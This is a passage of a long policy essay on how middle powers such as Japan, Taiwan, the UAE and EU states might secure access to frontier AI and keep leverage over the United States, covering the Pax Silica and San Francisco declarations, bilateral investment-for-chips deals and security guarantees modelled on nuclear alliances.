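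As Europe's main response, the European Commission had already proposed a package of laws and investments on 3 June, worth an estimated €422 billion over ten years, to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission had not settled who would pay. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control, and the economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble". In November Xinhua reported that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, planned seven large computing centres for about €30 billion. By comparison, Meta alone expects to invest $125 billion this year.

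These measures reduce dependence slowly, and none involves withholding chips or machines. Cooperation with Washington also continued, and in July the British and American testing institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3.

### Could access alone keep middle powers prosperous?

In an essay for Forethought, Davidson suggests that access to frontier AI might be enough to keep middle powers economically relevant indefinitely. Davidson presents the argument's two premises as hopes and gives no figures for either.

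The first premise is that AI companies will capture only a small part of the value AI creates, and the owners of complementary inputs, such as factories and expert know-how, will get the rest. Some historical evidence supports this. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the benefit of their innovations since 1948. Competition should also hold prices down, since several companies sell similar models and Chinese models are only months behind.

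But American AI companies pay large sums to cloud companies, which pay Nvidia, so money that the AI companies don't keep may still stay in the United States. An AI company could also charge much more if it pulled far ahead of the others, whereas Nordhaus's figure describes an economy in which rivals could usually copy an innovation within a few years.

The second premise is that most complementary inputs are outside the United States. This is true today if they are spread roughly like economic output, since the United States produces about a quarter of world output. But the rest includes China, which accounts for about a sixth of world output and nearly a third of manufacturing.

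Suppose that AI adds 100 a year to the world economy. If AI companies keep 20 and three-quarters of the rest goes abroad, foreigners get 60. If American chip and cloud companies take another 20, foreigners get 45. China would get about 10 of that, leaving 35 for other foreign countries. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the claim can hold even under quite pessimistic assumptions about the first premise, because middle powers would still do quite well out of 35.

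The more serious danger is that AI replaces the complementary inputs themselves. AI companies are trying to automate one of these, expert know-how. Leicht recalls the weavers of the early industrial revolution, who prospered briefly when machines made yarn cheap, until power looms replaced them. Leicht therefore advises middle powers to rely on bottlenecks, the things that become scarcer as intelligence becomes cheap, rather than on office work and services. Examples are industrial capacity in Germany and Japan, robotics in South Korea and Japan, and lithography in the Netherlands.

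Leicht adds a strategic reason for the leader to keep such partners strong. If AI mostly multiplies what factories and armies can already do, the size of that existing capacity matters. The United States has about 17% of world manufacturing and China nearly 30%, so American AI would have to raise output per factory around 1.7 times as much as Chinese AI to match China's total output. Japan, Germany and South Korea together have roughly 13%, which, added to the American share, would match China's without any lead in AI. The argument is strong while factories take years to build, but it fails if AI and robots can build them quickly in the United States, as Davidson's scenario of the United States producing 99% of world output implies.

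Access therefore looks sufficient for a decade or so of ordinary, fairly fast progress, but not indefinitely. Even during that decade, a middle power would have to use what it buys to benefit from it. High energy costs, scarce capital and slow planning have held back data centres in Europe, and a country that adopts AI late will gain less whatever its terms of access.

### Hosting, adopting and investing

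Three of Davidson's ideas for securing access depend on AI companies wanting middle powers as partners. The first is for middle powers to build data centres for the companies in return for guaranteed access. Computing power is scarce enough to make this attractive to the companies. Anthropic tightened its limits for paying users at busy times in March 2026, and by May it had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at xAI's Colossus site. Shamir thinks a company that needs European data centres would have reason to treat Europe as a partner.

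A reader commenting on Shamir's article makes a good objection. The June order applied to foreigners inside Anthropic's own offices, so it bound the company regardless of where its servers were. Europe could host every machine and still lose access. A host government could respond by cutting the power or seizing the building, but it would probably gain only the chips, because the company could erase its model first. Hosting therefore lets a middle power withhold computing from the company, but doesn't give it a model of its own. How much it can withhold depends on the share of the company's computing on its territory, which Washington can limit by refusing to license the chips.

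Davidson's second idea is to use AI so heavily that a cut-off would cost the companies a great deal, but it would cost the customer more. Suppose a country pays American AI companies $1 billion a year for services that are worth $6 billion to it. Ending the trade would cost the country $5 billion a year and the companies at most $1 billion. While it lasts, the shortage of computing power that makes hosting valuable would reduce the companies' loss further, because they could sell the freed capacity to other customers. Shamir sees some safety in European governments not yet having built American models deeply into their services. More adoption would make Europe richer but also more vulnerable to a cut-off.

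The third idea is to buy shares in AI companies in return for guarantees. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in its May funding round, so a 5% stake would have cost about $48 billion. A large sovereign wealth fund could afford that, but the stake would bring very little influence. Fortune reported in October that Anthropic's plan for going public leaves ordinary shareholders with almost no control. The United States can also block or freeze foreign investments on security grounds. A stake might still be a sensible hedge, because a country that lost ground to American AI would collect some of the profits.

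All three ideas bind companies, but the government cut off access in June, and the company complied the same evening even though it thought the order was mistaken. Companies can still lobby. Shamir says Nvidia was allowed to sell chips to China partly because China is an important market, though the same commenter replies that this only delayed the controls. A promise from the US government would be worth more than any company's, if it were credible.

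### Why leverage fades

The two sides' threats take effect at very different speeds. Anthropic's customers lost Fable within hours. If every middle power stopped supplying chips and machines tomorrow, American laboratories would have the same computing power next week as today. If the leader had planned to double its computing power every year, a complete stop would leave it with half the planned amount after one year and a quarter after two. This is a severe loss, but the leader would have that time to put pressure on the middle powers, beginning by restricting their access to AI. It might also finish the system it wanted with the chips it already had.

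Middle powers are therefore in a stronger position in a long dispute than in a short crisis. They could improve their position by keeping older open models ready for essential services, which would give their own embargo time to harm the leading power.

Chip production is also moving to the United States. TSMC has committed $165 billion to Arizona and said in 2025 that about 30% of its most advanced capacity would eventually be there. If American plants could supply 30% of the chips in the example above, the leader would have 65% of its planned computing power after one year of embargo and 48% after two. This shift would weaken Taiwan's position most. The Netherlands and Japan would lose less, because a factory in Arizona needs the same machines and photoresist as one in Taiwan. Dutch leverage over the United States might grow, since refusing to service the machines in Arizona would hurt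 American production directly.

Automation could eventually weaken middle powers' leverage as well. An AI that could design a better EUV machine would make ASML easier to replace, but somebody would still have to build the machine, with mirrors and lasers that only a few specialists know how to make. Leicht doubts that AI will necessarily strip middle powers of such niches, because countries tend to keep specialising in what they do relatively well even when a partner improves at everything. This is a good argument about trade but a weaker one about leverage, since a leader may keep buying Dutch machines because they are cheaper and still be able to do without them if the Dutch refuse to sell.

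Using leverage also speeds its decline. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by developing wireless. Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton business school, told Nolan that the control in the June order may give the United States more leverage now but encourage allies to depend on it less later. A Dutch or Japanese embargo would likewise encourage the United States to seek substitutes, and it has far more money than the middle powers to spend on them, and possibly better AI to help find them.

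Leicht advises middle powers to negotiate as early as they can, because the terms will get worse as AI becomes more important. They would have to trade supplies that the leader needs today for promises that still protect them after the leader can make its own chips.

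## Trade and supply-chain agreements

A middle power that follows Leicht's advice and negotiates early will want a written agreement. An agreement between states lasts only while both sides prefer keeping it to breaking it, but it can affect that preference by providing information, setting a standard for judging breaches, imposing a penalty for them, or creating groups at home that profit from the deal.

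Regularly sharing even dull information, such as the number of chips the leader plans to license next year, would make a middle power less likely to overestimate the chance of betrayal and break with the leader needlessly.

An agreed standard for breaches matters most when there are several partners. In the earlier example, ten middle powers are each worth 0.1 a year to the leader, which loses 1.9 if one of them stops cooperating for good. If the leader can gain 5 by turning on one partner, it will hold back only if it expects the victim and at least two others to stop cooperating. The others have an incentive to decide that the victim provoked the leader or that the case is unclear. Those excuses are harder to make if all ten have agreed beforehand that, say, withholding chip licences for more than 60 days is a breach.

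A government that wins a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) may raise tariffs on the loser by roughly as much as the breach cost it. But the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States has blocked appointments. A losing government can now avoid these tariffs by appealing, which leaves the case unresolved.

Agreements also create supporters. A company that builds a factory because of a deal will lobby to keep the deal, and so will the town around the factory. Supporters in the United States give its government a reason to honour the deal, and supporters in a middle power make that country more reluctant to break with the United States.

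### The Pax Silica Declaration

Pax Silica is the agreement with the most members. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched it on 12 December 2025 with representatives of six other countries, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). The *Pax Silica Declaration* they signed is about 500 words long and contains no numbers, dates or deadlines. In it, the signatories mostly "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek".

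For a middle power, the most important promise is that the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. They also list frontier models among the technologies they want to work on together, so the promise plausibly covers the best American AI. But the signatories commit only to try, and the declaration leaves open who counts as a trusted partner, who decides this, and how much access a partner should get.

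Britain, Japan and South Korea had all signed the declaration by June 2026, when the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models. A Japanese official could have argued that withdrawing access overnight was inconsistent with endeavouring to provide it. An American official could have answered that the government was dealing with a security problem and restored most of the access within three weeks. The declaration provides no way to settle this disagreement, because it does not define a breach and has no dispute procedure or penalty.

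It also has no rules on leaving, so a member can leave at any time. The United States, Mexico and Canada must give each other six months' notice before leaving their trade agreement. A similar rule for AI would help middle powers a great deal, because a cut-off by the leader hurts them much sooner than their own cut-offs hurt the leader.

The wording of the Pax Silica declaration may not be entirely fixed. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces a version with a paragraph recalling President Trump's call for a new era of American-led economic diplomacy. The copy on a Lithuanian government website lacks that paragraph. Somebody may have dropped it to make the declaration easier for Europeans to sign, though this is a guess.

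### From seven signatories to 25

The first seven signatories of Pax Silica were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. The UAE and Qatar joined in January and India in February. Many of the rest, including Germany, Greece, Chile, Panama and Kazakhstan, signed around the time of a summit in Washington in late June.

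The European Commission signed for the EU at that summit, while Anthropic's models were still switched off. Its notice, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), describes both the signature and the package of laws the Commission had proposed three weeks earlier as contributions to Europe's "tech sovereignty". The declaration can fit that aim because its signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies". Washington takes this to mean dependence on China, but a European official can apply the same phrase to American cloud companies.

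Even more countries have signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement from June. ITIF counts 35 signatories and says the statement is meant to widen access to AI, increase its development and use, and improve digital infrastructure.

These numbers are weak evidence of how firmly the members are committed. A government that planned to switch to Chinese suppliers next year could sign as readily as a loyal one, because it would give up almost nothing by signing. Singapore and Kazakhstan also belong to the World AI Cooperation Organization, China's rival group. Taiwan, despite its importance to the supply chain, has taken part only as an observer.

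### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a more detailed document, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) quotes the State Department as saying that the declaration turns shared principles into "a working partnership with a common baseline".

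The baseline defines sensitive technologies as the goods, software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capabilities that AI supply chains need, including those that would give a hostile state a military advantage or undue economic leverage. Its definition of critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, communications, energy networks and digital platforms. The signatories agree that disruption or hostile control of this infrastructure could do their economies significant harm. They call protecting it "a shared endeavour" and affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all".

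This language resembles that of a defence treaty, but it doesn't commit members to any specific response to an attack. The UAE signed eight months after Iranian drones struck two data centres on its territory, yet other members have no obligation under the declaration to help defend it against another strike.

Signing the Pax Silica declaration may make restraint a little more likely. A government that has called AI infrastructure a common responsibility would find it awkward to sabotage that infrastructure, and officials who opposed an attack could cite its signature. But the ten signatories were already among the states least likely to attack. Russia and Iran, which have more reason to do so, are not members.

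The proposed working groups could matter more. There are five of them:

- policies that encourage innovation
- the use of advanced AI in important industries
- cooperation across the supply chain
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security
- security and resilience

Officials who meet every few months learn what their counterparts worry about and can warn them of new export rules. If American officials had to explain a planned cut-off to a working group first, allies would at least hear of it before the public did. So far the groups are only a proposal, and the members have not agreed to explain cut-offs in advance.

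The declaration does much less to set standards and penalties. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes it as political cooperation, without new tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, adds that the members have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding system for restricting exports to China. A definition of "critical infrastructure" helps to identify an attack by an outsider, but it doesn't help a partner show that the leader has treated it unfairly.

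Fewer than half of Pax Silica's members signed at first. The Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to follow within days, although some EU members feared that Washington's rules were too broad and would limit their technology policy. Nine days after that report, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still reported only nine partners. The Dutch signature would matter most because ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment, is based in the Netherlands.

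### Little money so far

Spending could give companies and regions a stake in Pax Silica that signatures do not. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records that the department had spent any of it. Even the full sum would be tiny for this industry, since TSMC plans to invest 660 times as much in Arizona.

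The most concrete project is a "Silicon Highway" for cargo, starting in Panama. Software would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to flag suspicious shipments and speed up the rest. On 12 August the State Department invited bids for up to $50 million, and it closed the competition eight days later. The public listing gave the programme's total funding as $0, possibly because of a clerical error. By mid-November Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm a winner.

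If it works, the system would provide information that vague declarations lack, such as where chips really go, though most of it might flow to Washington. Whoever ran the system could see much of the partners' trade and influence whose cargo moved quickly. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon and chokepoint effects. Customs decisions would remain subject to national law, so Panama could in principle overrule the system.

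### Three deals with money or chips in them

The United States has made its larger bargains through bilateral agreements. Those with Japan, Taiwan and the UAE are the most relevant to AI.

| | Japan | Taiwan | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Memorandum, September 2025 | Memorandum, January 2026, and trade agreement, February 2026 | Framework, May 2025 |
| What the partner offers | $550 billion of investment in the United States by 19 January 2029 | At least $250 billion of company investment and $250 billion of state credit guarantees | Investment in American data centres at least as large as those at home, and safeguards against chip smuggling |
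| What the United States offers | 15% tariff on most goods, including cars | 15% tariff on most goods, and a duty-free allowance for chips | Access to advanced chips, reportedly up to 500,000 a year |
| Legal force | Not binding, by its own terms | Trade agreement binding once both sides complete their legal procedures | Framework not binding, but export licences carry enforceable conditions |
| Early results | First projects, worth about $36 billion, named in February 2026 | TSMC plants already under way in Arizona | Licence in November 2025 for up to 35,000 top Nvidia chips for the Emirati company G42 |

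Japan's deal has the most lopsided written terms. The American president chooses the projects, and Japan has 45 business days to provide the money. The two countries split a project's earnings equally until Japan has recovered an agreed sum, after which the United States takes 90%. Suppose Japan puts $10 billion into a power plant that earns $2 billion a year for 30 years. Ignoring interest, Japan would receive $1 billion a year for ten years and then $0.2 billion a year, or $14 billion in all, while the United States would receive $46 billion.

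Under the memorandum, the United States may raise tariffs on Japanese goods if Japan declines to fund a project. The memorandum sets a standard and a penalty only for Japan. If the United States raised tariffs without cause, Japan could stop investing but could not recover what it had already spent on power plants in Ohio.

Japan had an understandable reason to accept the deal, which cut the American tariff on its cars from 27.5% to 15% within two weeks. Japan may also gain political allies in the states that receive the money. The largest of the first projects is a 9.2-gigawatt gas power plant in Ohio, intended partly for AI data centres. Ohio's politicians will want it finished, but once it is running, they will have less reason to care how Washington treats Japan.

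The investments are due by the last full day of President Trump's term. This suits a president who wants to show results, but it means that Japan will have paid in full just as his successor takes over. This makes Patell and Guest's type shift problem unusually easy to date.

Taiwan's deal shows most clearly how an agreement can improve a partner's position now and weaken it later. While a Taiwanese company is building a chip plant in the United States, each year it may import chips equal to 2.5 times the plant's planned annual output without paying American chip tariffs. Once the plant is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its output. To keep the larger allowance, the company has to keep starting new plants there.

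In the model, this raises c, the yearly value of cooperation to Taiwan, but lowers b, the value of Taiwan's cooperation to the leader. Commerce Secretary Lutnick has talked about moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's negotiator called that impossible, and Lutnick's total of $250 billion includes $100 billion that TSMC had already promised in 2025. The move will therefore probably be slower than these figures suggest, but nothing in the deal compensates Taiwan for the leverage it loses.

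The trade agreement needed the approval of Taiwan's legislature, where opposition parties have a majority. Eight days after the two sides signed it, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law President Trump had used for his general tariffs did not authorise tariffs. Japan and Taiwan had both made concessions partly to lower those tariffs. The ruling therefore removed part of the benefit they had negotiated, and neither agreement entitles them to compensation. They remain under pressure because the tariffs on cars and the threatened tariffs on chips rest on a different law.

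The UAE's deal depends least on trust, because the two sides can exchange chips and investment in instalments. Suppose each instalment is worth 5 to the giver and 8 to the receiver, so that both gain 3 from every exchange. A side that takes an instalment without giving its own keeps the 5 but loses the 3 it would have gained from each later exchange. Cheating therefore leaves it worse off if at least two more exchanges would have followed.

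Repeated exchange sustains cooperation only if the two sides don't know when it will end. If they know which exchange will be the last, each expects the other to cheat on it. Neither then has a reason to honour the exchange before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange. A deal with no final date, such as the Emirati one, is safer in this respect than one with a final date, such as Japan's.

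The instalments have come slowly. Commerce first licensed chips for American companies operating in the UAE, and only later for G42, whose licence covered about a third of the yearly number that early reports had mentioned for it. Washington attached security and reporting conditions to the licences to keep the chips from reaching China. The war with Iran has since made the plan riskier.

The UAE does get a lasting benefit, because chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working if relations with the United States worsened, although American companies would run most of them. In return, the United States would hold Emirati investments that it could freeze. Each side would have valuable property within the other's reach, which is a better safeguard than anything in Pax Silica's two declarations.

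### Critics and defenders

The most common criticism of Pax Silica is that it is not binding. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed the founding declaration is a political statement without legal force. Others complain that it would constrain Europe too much. French critics described it as an attempt to "colonize Europe", and Ding Chun, a Europe specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, warned that members could come under pressure to buy American technology and follow American export rules.

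Both complaints can be right. A declaration without legal force doesn't protect a weak member from a strong one, and the strong one can still use meetings and projects to press its demands. The Netherlands faced such demands years before Pax Silica existed, when it restricted ASML's sales to China under American pressure.

China objects that the group is aimed at it. Science and Technology Daily, an official newspaper, accuses the members of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. Tao's article also appeared in Chinese state media, which have an obvious interest in keeping Europeans out. But the objection is hard to dispute, because China is the only plausible main target of the San Francisco Declaration's passages on economic coercion and "non-market" practices, even though the declaration does not name it. This is a real drawback of membership for middle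 powers that export to China, and it also weakens the alternative to the US that gives them some bargaining power in Washington.

Helberg argues that shared economic incentives will hold the allies together. According to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), he told an audience in June, when speaking of trusted AI and secure supply chains, that "No country can answer those questions alone." In November he said that the technology for designing chips, the machines that make them and the ports that ship them may all be in different countries.

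*The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, from ORF America, the American affiliate of an Indian think tank, defends the loose structure. It argues that a short declaration lets many countries join, and separate agreements then draw on each country's strengths, whether in minerals, chips or energy. This is a good argument, because a binding treaty among 25 governments would have taken years to negotiate, and AI would have changed a great deal before the treaty took effect.

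ORF America calls this a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which each partner negotiates separately with the United States. Japan's memorandum gives Taiwan no rights, and South Korea has not promised to respond if Washington mistreats the UAE. The lack of a joint penalty for such mistreatment is a serious drawback for the partners' safety, because one could protect even a weak partner. The United States has no reason to propose one.

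Middle powers could write their own agreement to deter economic coercion. The EU already has something similar in its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023. The law defines coercion as using or threatening trade or investment measures to interfere in the choices of the EU or a member state, and it lets the EU respond with tariffs, limits on services and other restrictions. The process is slow, because the Commission may take four months to examine a case before member states vote on whether it is coercion. The law also doesn't include Japan and South Korea, whose photoresist and memory chips would make the threat of retaliation much stronger.

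### Protests in the Philippines

The Philippines joined Pax Silica in April 2026 and offered 4,000 acres at New Clark City, north of Manila, for an industrial hub. Factories there would process materials and make electronics for the American supply chain. Supporters hope foreign investment will bring better jobs and help Filipino companies move beyond simple assembly work.

Farmers' organisations called the project a "massive sellout" and feared losing land and water. Other critics warned that the country would export raw nickel and copper while the profitable work stayed abroad. Some added that factories so important to the United States would become targets in a regional war, a reasonable fear after the strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. A trade ministry official replied that the foreign companies would have to pay for any damage to local communities.

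The most bitter dispute was over which country's law would apply in the zone. In May the head of the Philippine agency responsible for the land said his government had refused a US request for the zone to operate under American law and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said he had only wanted legal certainty for investors.

Protesters gathered outside the American embassy in Manila in August. By mid-November there were tens of thousands, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reported the day after the ten governments signed the pact in San Francisco. Kapatid, a support group for political prisoners, counted 306 new prisoners after one day of arrests.

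All of this makes the Philippines a less reliable partner, though no more likely to attack a data centre, because the next president could win votes by promising to cancel the hub. The losses are easy to see, such as farmers losing their fields, while most of the gains are years away and may go to investors and skilled workers. Putting the hub under American law might have reassured investors, but it would have given the protesters an even stronger argument. If the hub hired and trained local people early, it would have local supporters by the next presidential election in 2028.

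## Security guarantees

A security guarantee is one state's promise to defend another against attack. Neither of Pax Silica's declarations contains one, but older treaties protect most of the countries that supply the leader with chips and machines. A middle power that attacked its guarantor's data centres would lose this protection, so the guarantee makes cooperation more valuable. Suppose that protection accounts for 0.4 of the yearly benefit of 1 that cooperation brings in the earlier model. With a 5% yearly chance of betrayal, cooperation is worth about 10 with the guarantee and about 6 without it, barely more than the attack in that example. For South Korea, whose capital is within range of North Korean artillery, 0.4 is probably too low.

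Protection against third parties also makes a partner less nervous. If Japan did not trust anyone to help it against China, it would want more missiles, perhaps nuclear weapons, and a say over any technology that might decide a war.

The guarantor's reputation is at stake too. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* finds that American concern for this reputation, or a willingness to adopt allies' interests, helped draw the United States into wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. But allies do not want the guarantor to fight for everyone. *What Allies Want* (Henry, 2020) distinguishes loyalty from reliability. Japan might be relieved if the United States stayed out of another ally's reckless war that could spread to Japan, but it would be alarmed if the United States abandoned an ally in a position like its own.

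### Abandonment and entrapment

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), the political scientist Glenn Snyder describes two fears that allies have about each other. They fear abandonment, in which an ally breaks its promise when its help is needed, and entrapment, in which an ally drags them into a war over interests they do not share, or share only in part. Reducing one risk often increases the other. If a state supports its ally firmly, the ally is less likely to desert it but may take more risks. A vague promise leaves the state freer to stay out of a war and, Snyder notes, gives it more bargaining power over the ally.

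The Stimson Center's *Fit for Purpose?*, based on a 2025 survey, found that foreign policy elites in 24 countries allied with the United States, as well as in Israel and Taiwan, fear entrapment as much as abandonment. The United States may have less reason to fear entrapment. According to RAND, scholars have found no war that it fought because its promise to defend an ally had emboldened that ally to behave aggressively.

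An AI lead both raises and lowers the risk that a guarantor will abandon its ally. Allies have long had to worry about this because defending them might lead to the destruction of the guarantor's own cities. Van Hooft (2026) explains in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* that an attack threatens the ally's existence but not the guarantor's, so the ally has reason to doubt the promise. The United States responded by stationing thousands of troops in allied countries, keeping military options short of all-out nuclear war, and looking for ways to limit the damage an enemy could do to America. AI that improved missile defence would help limit that damage and make the promise less dangerous to keep.

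The same AI could also make the ally less worth defending. Suppose the leader would lose 12 by fighting a war in the ally's defence and gains 1 a year from the ally's cooperation, or 20 in total at the discount factor used earlier. The leader would fight. But if AI reduces the loss from war to 3 and the gain from cooperation to 0.1 a year, or 2 in total, the leader would not fight unless preserving its reputation with other allies is worth more than 1. Those allies may also have lost most of their value to the leader.

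Snyder describes another kind of dependence that could last longer. During the Cold War the United States needed to keep the Soviet Union from controlling Western Europe, even though it did not rely on European armies to survive. Similarly, Washington would not want China to control Taiwan's factories even if American factories could make every chip the United States needed. This interest protects Taiwan only while China is a serious competitor, and a leader with a decisive strategic advantage would no longer have one.

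The partner's risk of entrapment, or being drawn into the leader's wars, grows. A leading power with much better weapons may expect to win wars easily, and start them without asking its allies. Allies that host its data centres could then become targets.

### When the guarantor is the danger

The main weakness of a security guarantee is that it protects a country against other countries, but not against the guarantor. It may even make the country more vulnerable to the guarantor, because a protected country can let its own forces shrink and make the rest dependent on the guarantor's weapons, spare parts and software.

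In early 2026, the Trump administration announced that it intended to acquire Greenland, a Danish territory, by any means necessary. Denmark and the United States both belong to NATO, whose treaty commits members to settle disputes peacefully. But NATO decides by consensus, so the United States could have blocked a joint response if it had attacked. Van Hooft thinks the threat and the decision to go to war with Iran without notifying allies both damaged American credibility.

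A middle power can look for a second guarantor. In March 2026 President Macron announced that France would enlarge its nuclear arsenal and coordinate with several allies on deterrence. Van Hooft expects doubts about American protection to lead more countries to buy accurate long-range missiles. These countries want the missiles for use against Russia, China and North Korea, but could also hit American data centres in their own regions. A weaker American guarantee may therefore leave allies with less reason not to attack data centres and more ability to do so.

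### The nuclear bargain

The nearest precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and committed members to the fullest possible exchange of civilian equipment, materials and knowledge. American allies also had security guarantees outside the treaty, which van Hooft considers crucial in dissuading them from building their own bombs. As in Davidson's bargain, weaker states gave up a dangerous option in return for the civilian benefits of a technology and some safety from its military use.

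There is good evidence that security guarantees helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combines a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and concludes that guarantees significantly reduce a country's inclination to seek nuclear weapons. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) finds that the only weak states to acquire them are those without an ironclad guarantee.

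But many protected countries still considered getting nuclear weapons. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, finds that 12 of 27 American client states explored or pursued them during the Cold War. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, finds that five of 14 NATO allies had at least considered it by the 1970s, compared with one of seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The United States gave guarantees mostly to countries in danger, which already had the strongest reasons to want a bomb, and the Soviet Union controlled its allies much more tightly, so these figures do not show that American guarantees made countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

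West Germany is Gerzhoy's main case. It had a treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of American troops, and access to American nuclear weapons on its soil, yet it remained interested in acquiring its own nuclear weapons. Gerzhoy argues that a threatened country can never be sure its protector will still be willing to fight in 20 years. To stop such a country from seeking nuclear weapons, the protector has to threaten to abandon it if it continues and promise to keep protecting it if it gives them up. This works best on a country that depends heavily on the protector's forces. In Gerzhoy's account, West Germany gave up its nuclear ambitions only after the United States had made both the threat and the promise.

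Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds this persuasive but asks how much reassurance is enough. West Germany became interested in nuclear weapons again after President Johnson dropped a plan for a jointly controlled nuclear force, even though American troops stayed. Lanoszka's more basic objection is that if fear of abandonment makes a country want the bomb, threatening to abandon it could make it want the bomb more.

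Lanoszka argues that allies judge a guarantee mainly by the troops behind it, and that economic and technological pressure works better than military threats once an ally has begun a weapons programme. In 1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States extend to South Korea the "nuclear umbrella policy" it already had for Japan. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had a defence treaty with the United States and American nuclear weapons on its territory. But President Carter was planning to withdraw American ground troops, and the treaty evidently did not make up for that. Carter later dropped the plan.

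An AI leader should reassure its partners early. Lanoszka concludes that it is easier to deter interest in nuclear weapons than to end it once it has begun, and the same is probably true of interest in attacking data centres. A threat to abandon a partner may also come too late to stop an attack. A nuclear programme takes years and spies often discover it, which gave Washington time to put pressure on West Germany and South Korea, but a government could prepare a cyberattack in months without its protector noticing.

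### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, although Moscow controlled their launch. Ukraine agreed to give them up. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to seek action from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. The memorandum's title uses the term "security assurances" because the United States did not want to promise to fight for Ukraine.

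Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons but no troops, as the Budapest Memorandum allowed. Van Hooft notes that the second Trump administration ended American aid in 2025.

Ukraine could not have used its weapons without years of work, and keeping them would have brought pressure from both Moscow and Washington, so the common claim that this proves Ukraine should have kept them is doubtful. The memorandum better shows the problem with relying on a promise from the likely attacker, since Ukraine most needed Russia to keep its promise when Russia was least likely to do so. The economic promise failed first, in the summer of 2013, when Russia held up Ukrainian goods at the border to discourage a trade agreement with the EU. The other signatories had no obligation to respond.

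Russia did keep one part of the settlement by supplying fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in return for the uranium in the warheads. Ukraine received that fuel within a few years and Russia could not take it back, whereas Russia had to keep its promise about borders indefinitely.

### How AI differs from the bomb

American nuclear protection left allies free to grow rich. Japan's economy was about 8% of the size of America's in 1960 and about 70% in 1995, at market exchange rates. This growth gave the United States more reason to defend Japan. An AI leader could defend Japan against China and still ruin Japanese companies by automating what they sell, without breaking any promise. Japan would then have little to offer the country it relied on for protection.

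The civilian side of the bargain is also less secure with AI than with nuclear power. A country that buys a nuclear reactor has it on its own land, can store fuel, and can buy more from several suppliers. Access to an AI model can end within hours, as Anthropic's customers found in June. Open models are more like reactors because a country can keep them.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors mostly check the states without nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would need inspectors to check the leading power, because its partners' main worry is how it will use its advantage. The treaty is a discouraging precedent for this. Article VI commits the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but it sets no deadline and provides no inspectors, and more than 50 years later all of them still have nuclear weapons.

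Leicht nevertheless finds the nuclear alliances a useful model. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht imagines a future in which the United States and China treat their best AI as a military secret and share it only with trusted partners. To become trusted partners, middle powers would have to be indispensable and able to keep secrets, like the NATO allies that host American nuclear weapons. But those allies have limited control over the weapons, which stay in American hands in peacetime and can be used only with the American president's permission.

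### What the current promises cover

The United States has made very different promises to the countries that supply or host its AI infrastructure.

| | Main text | American promise after an attack | Would it cover a data centre there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO members, such as the Netherlands, Germany and Britain | Treaty, 1949 | Treat it as an attack on all members and take the action it "deems necessary" | Yes, in Europe or North America |
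| Japan | Treaty, 1960 | Act to meet the common danger | Yes, in territory Japan administers |
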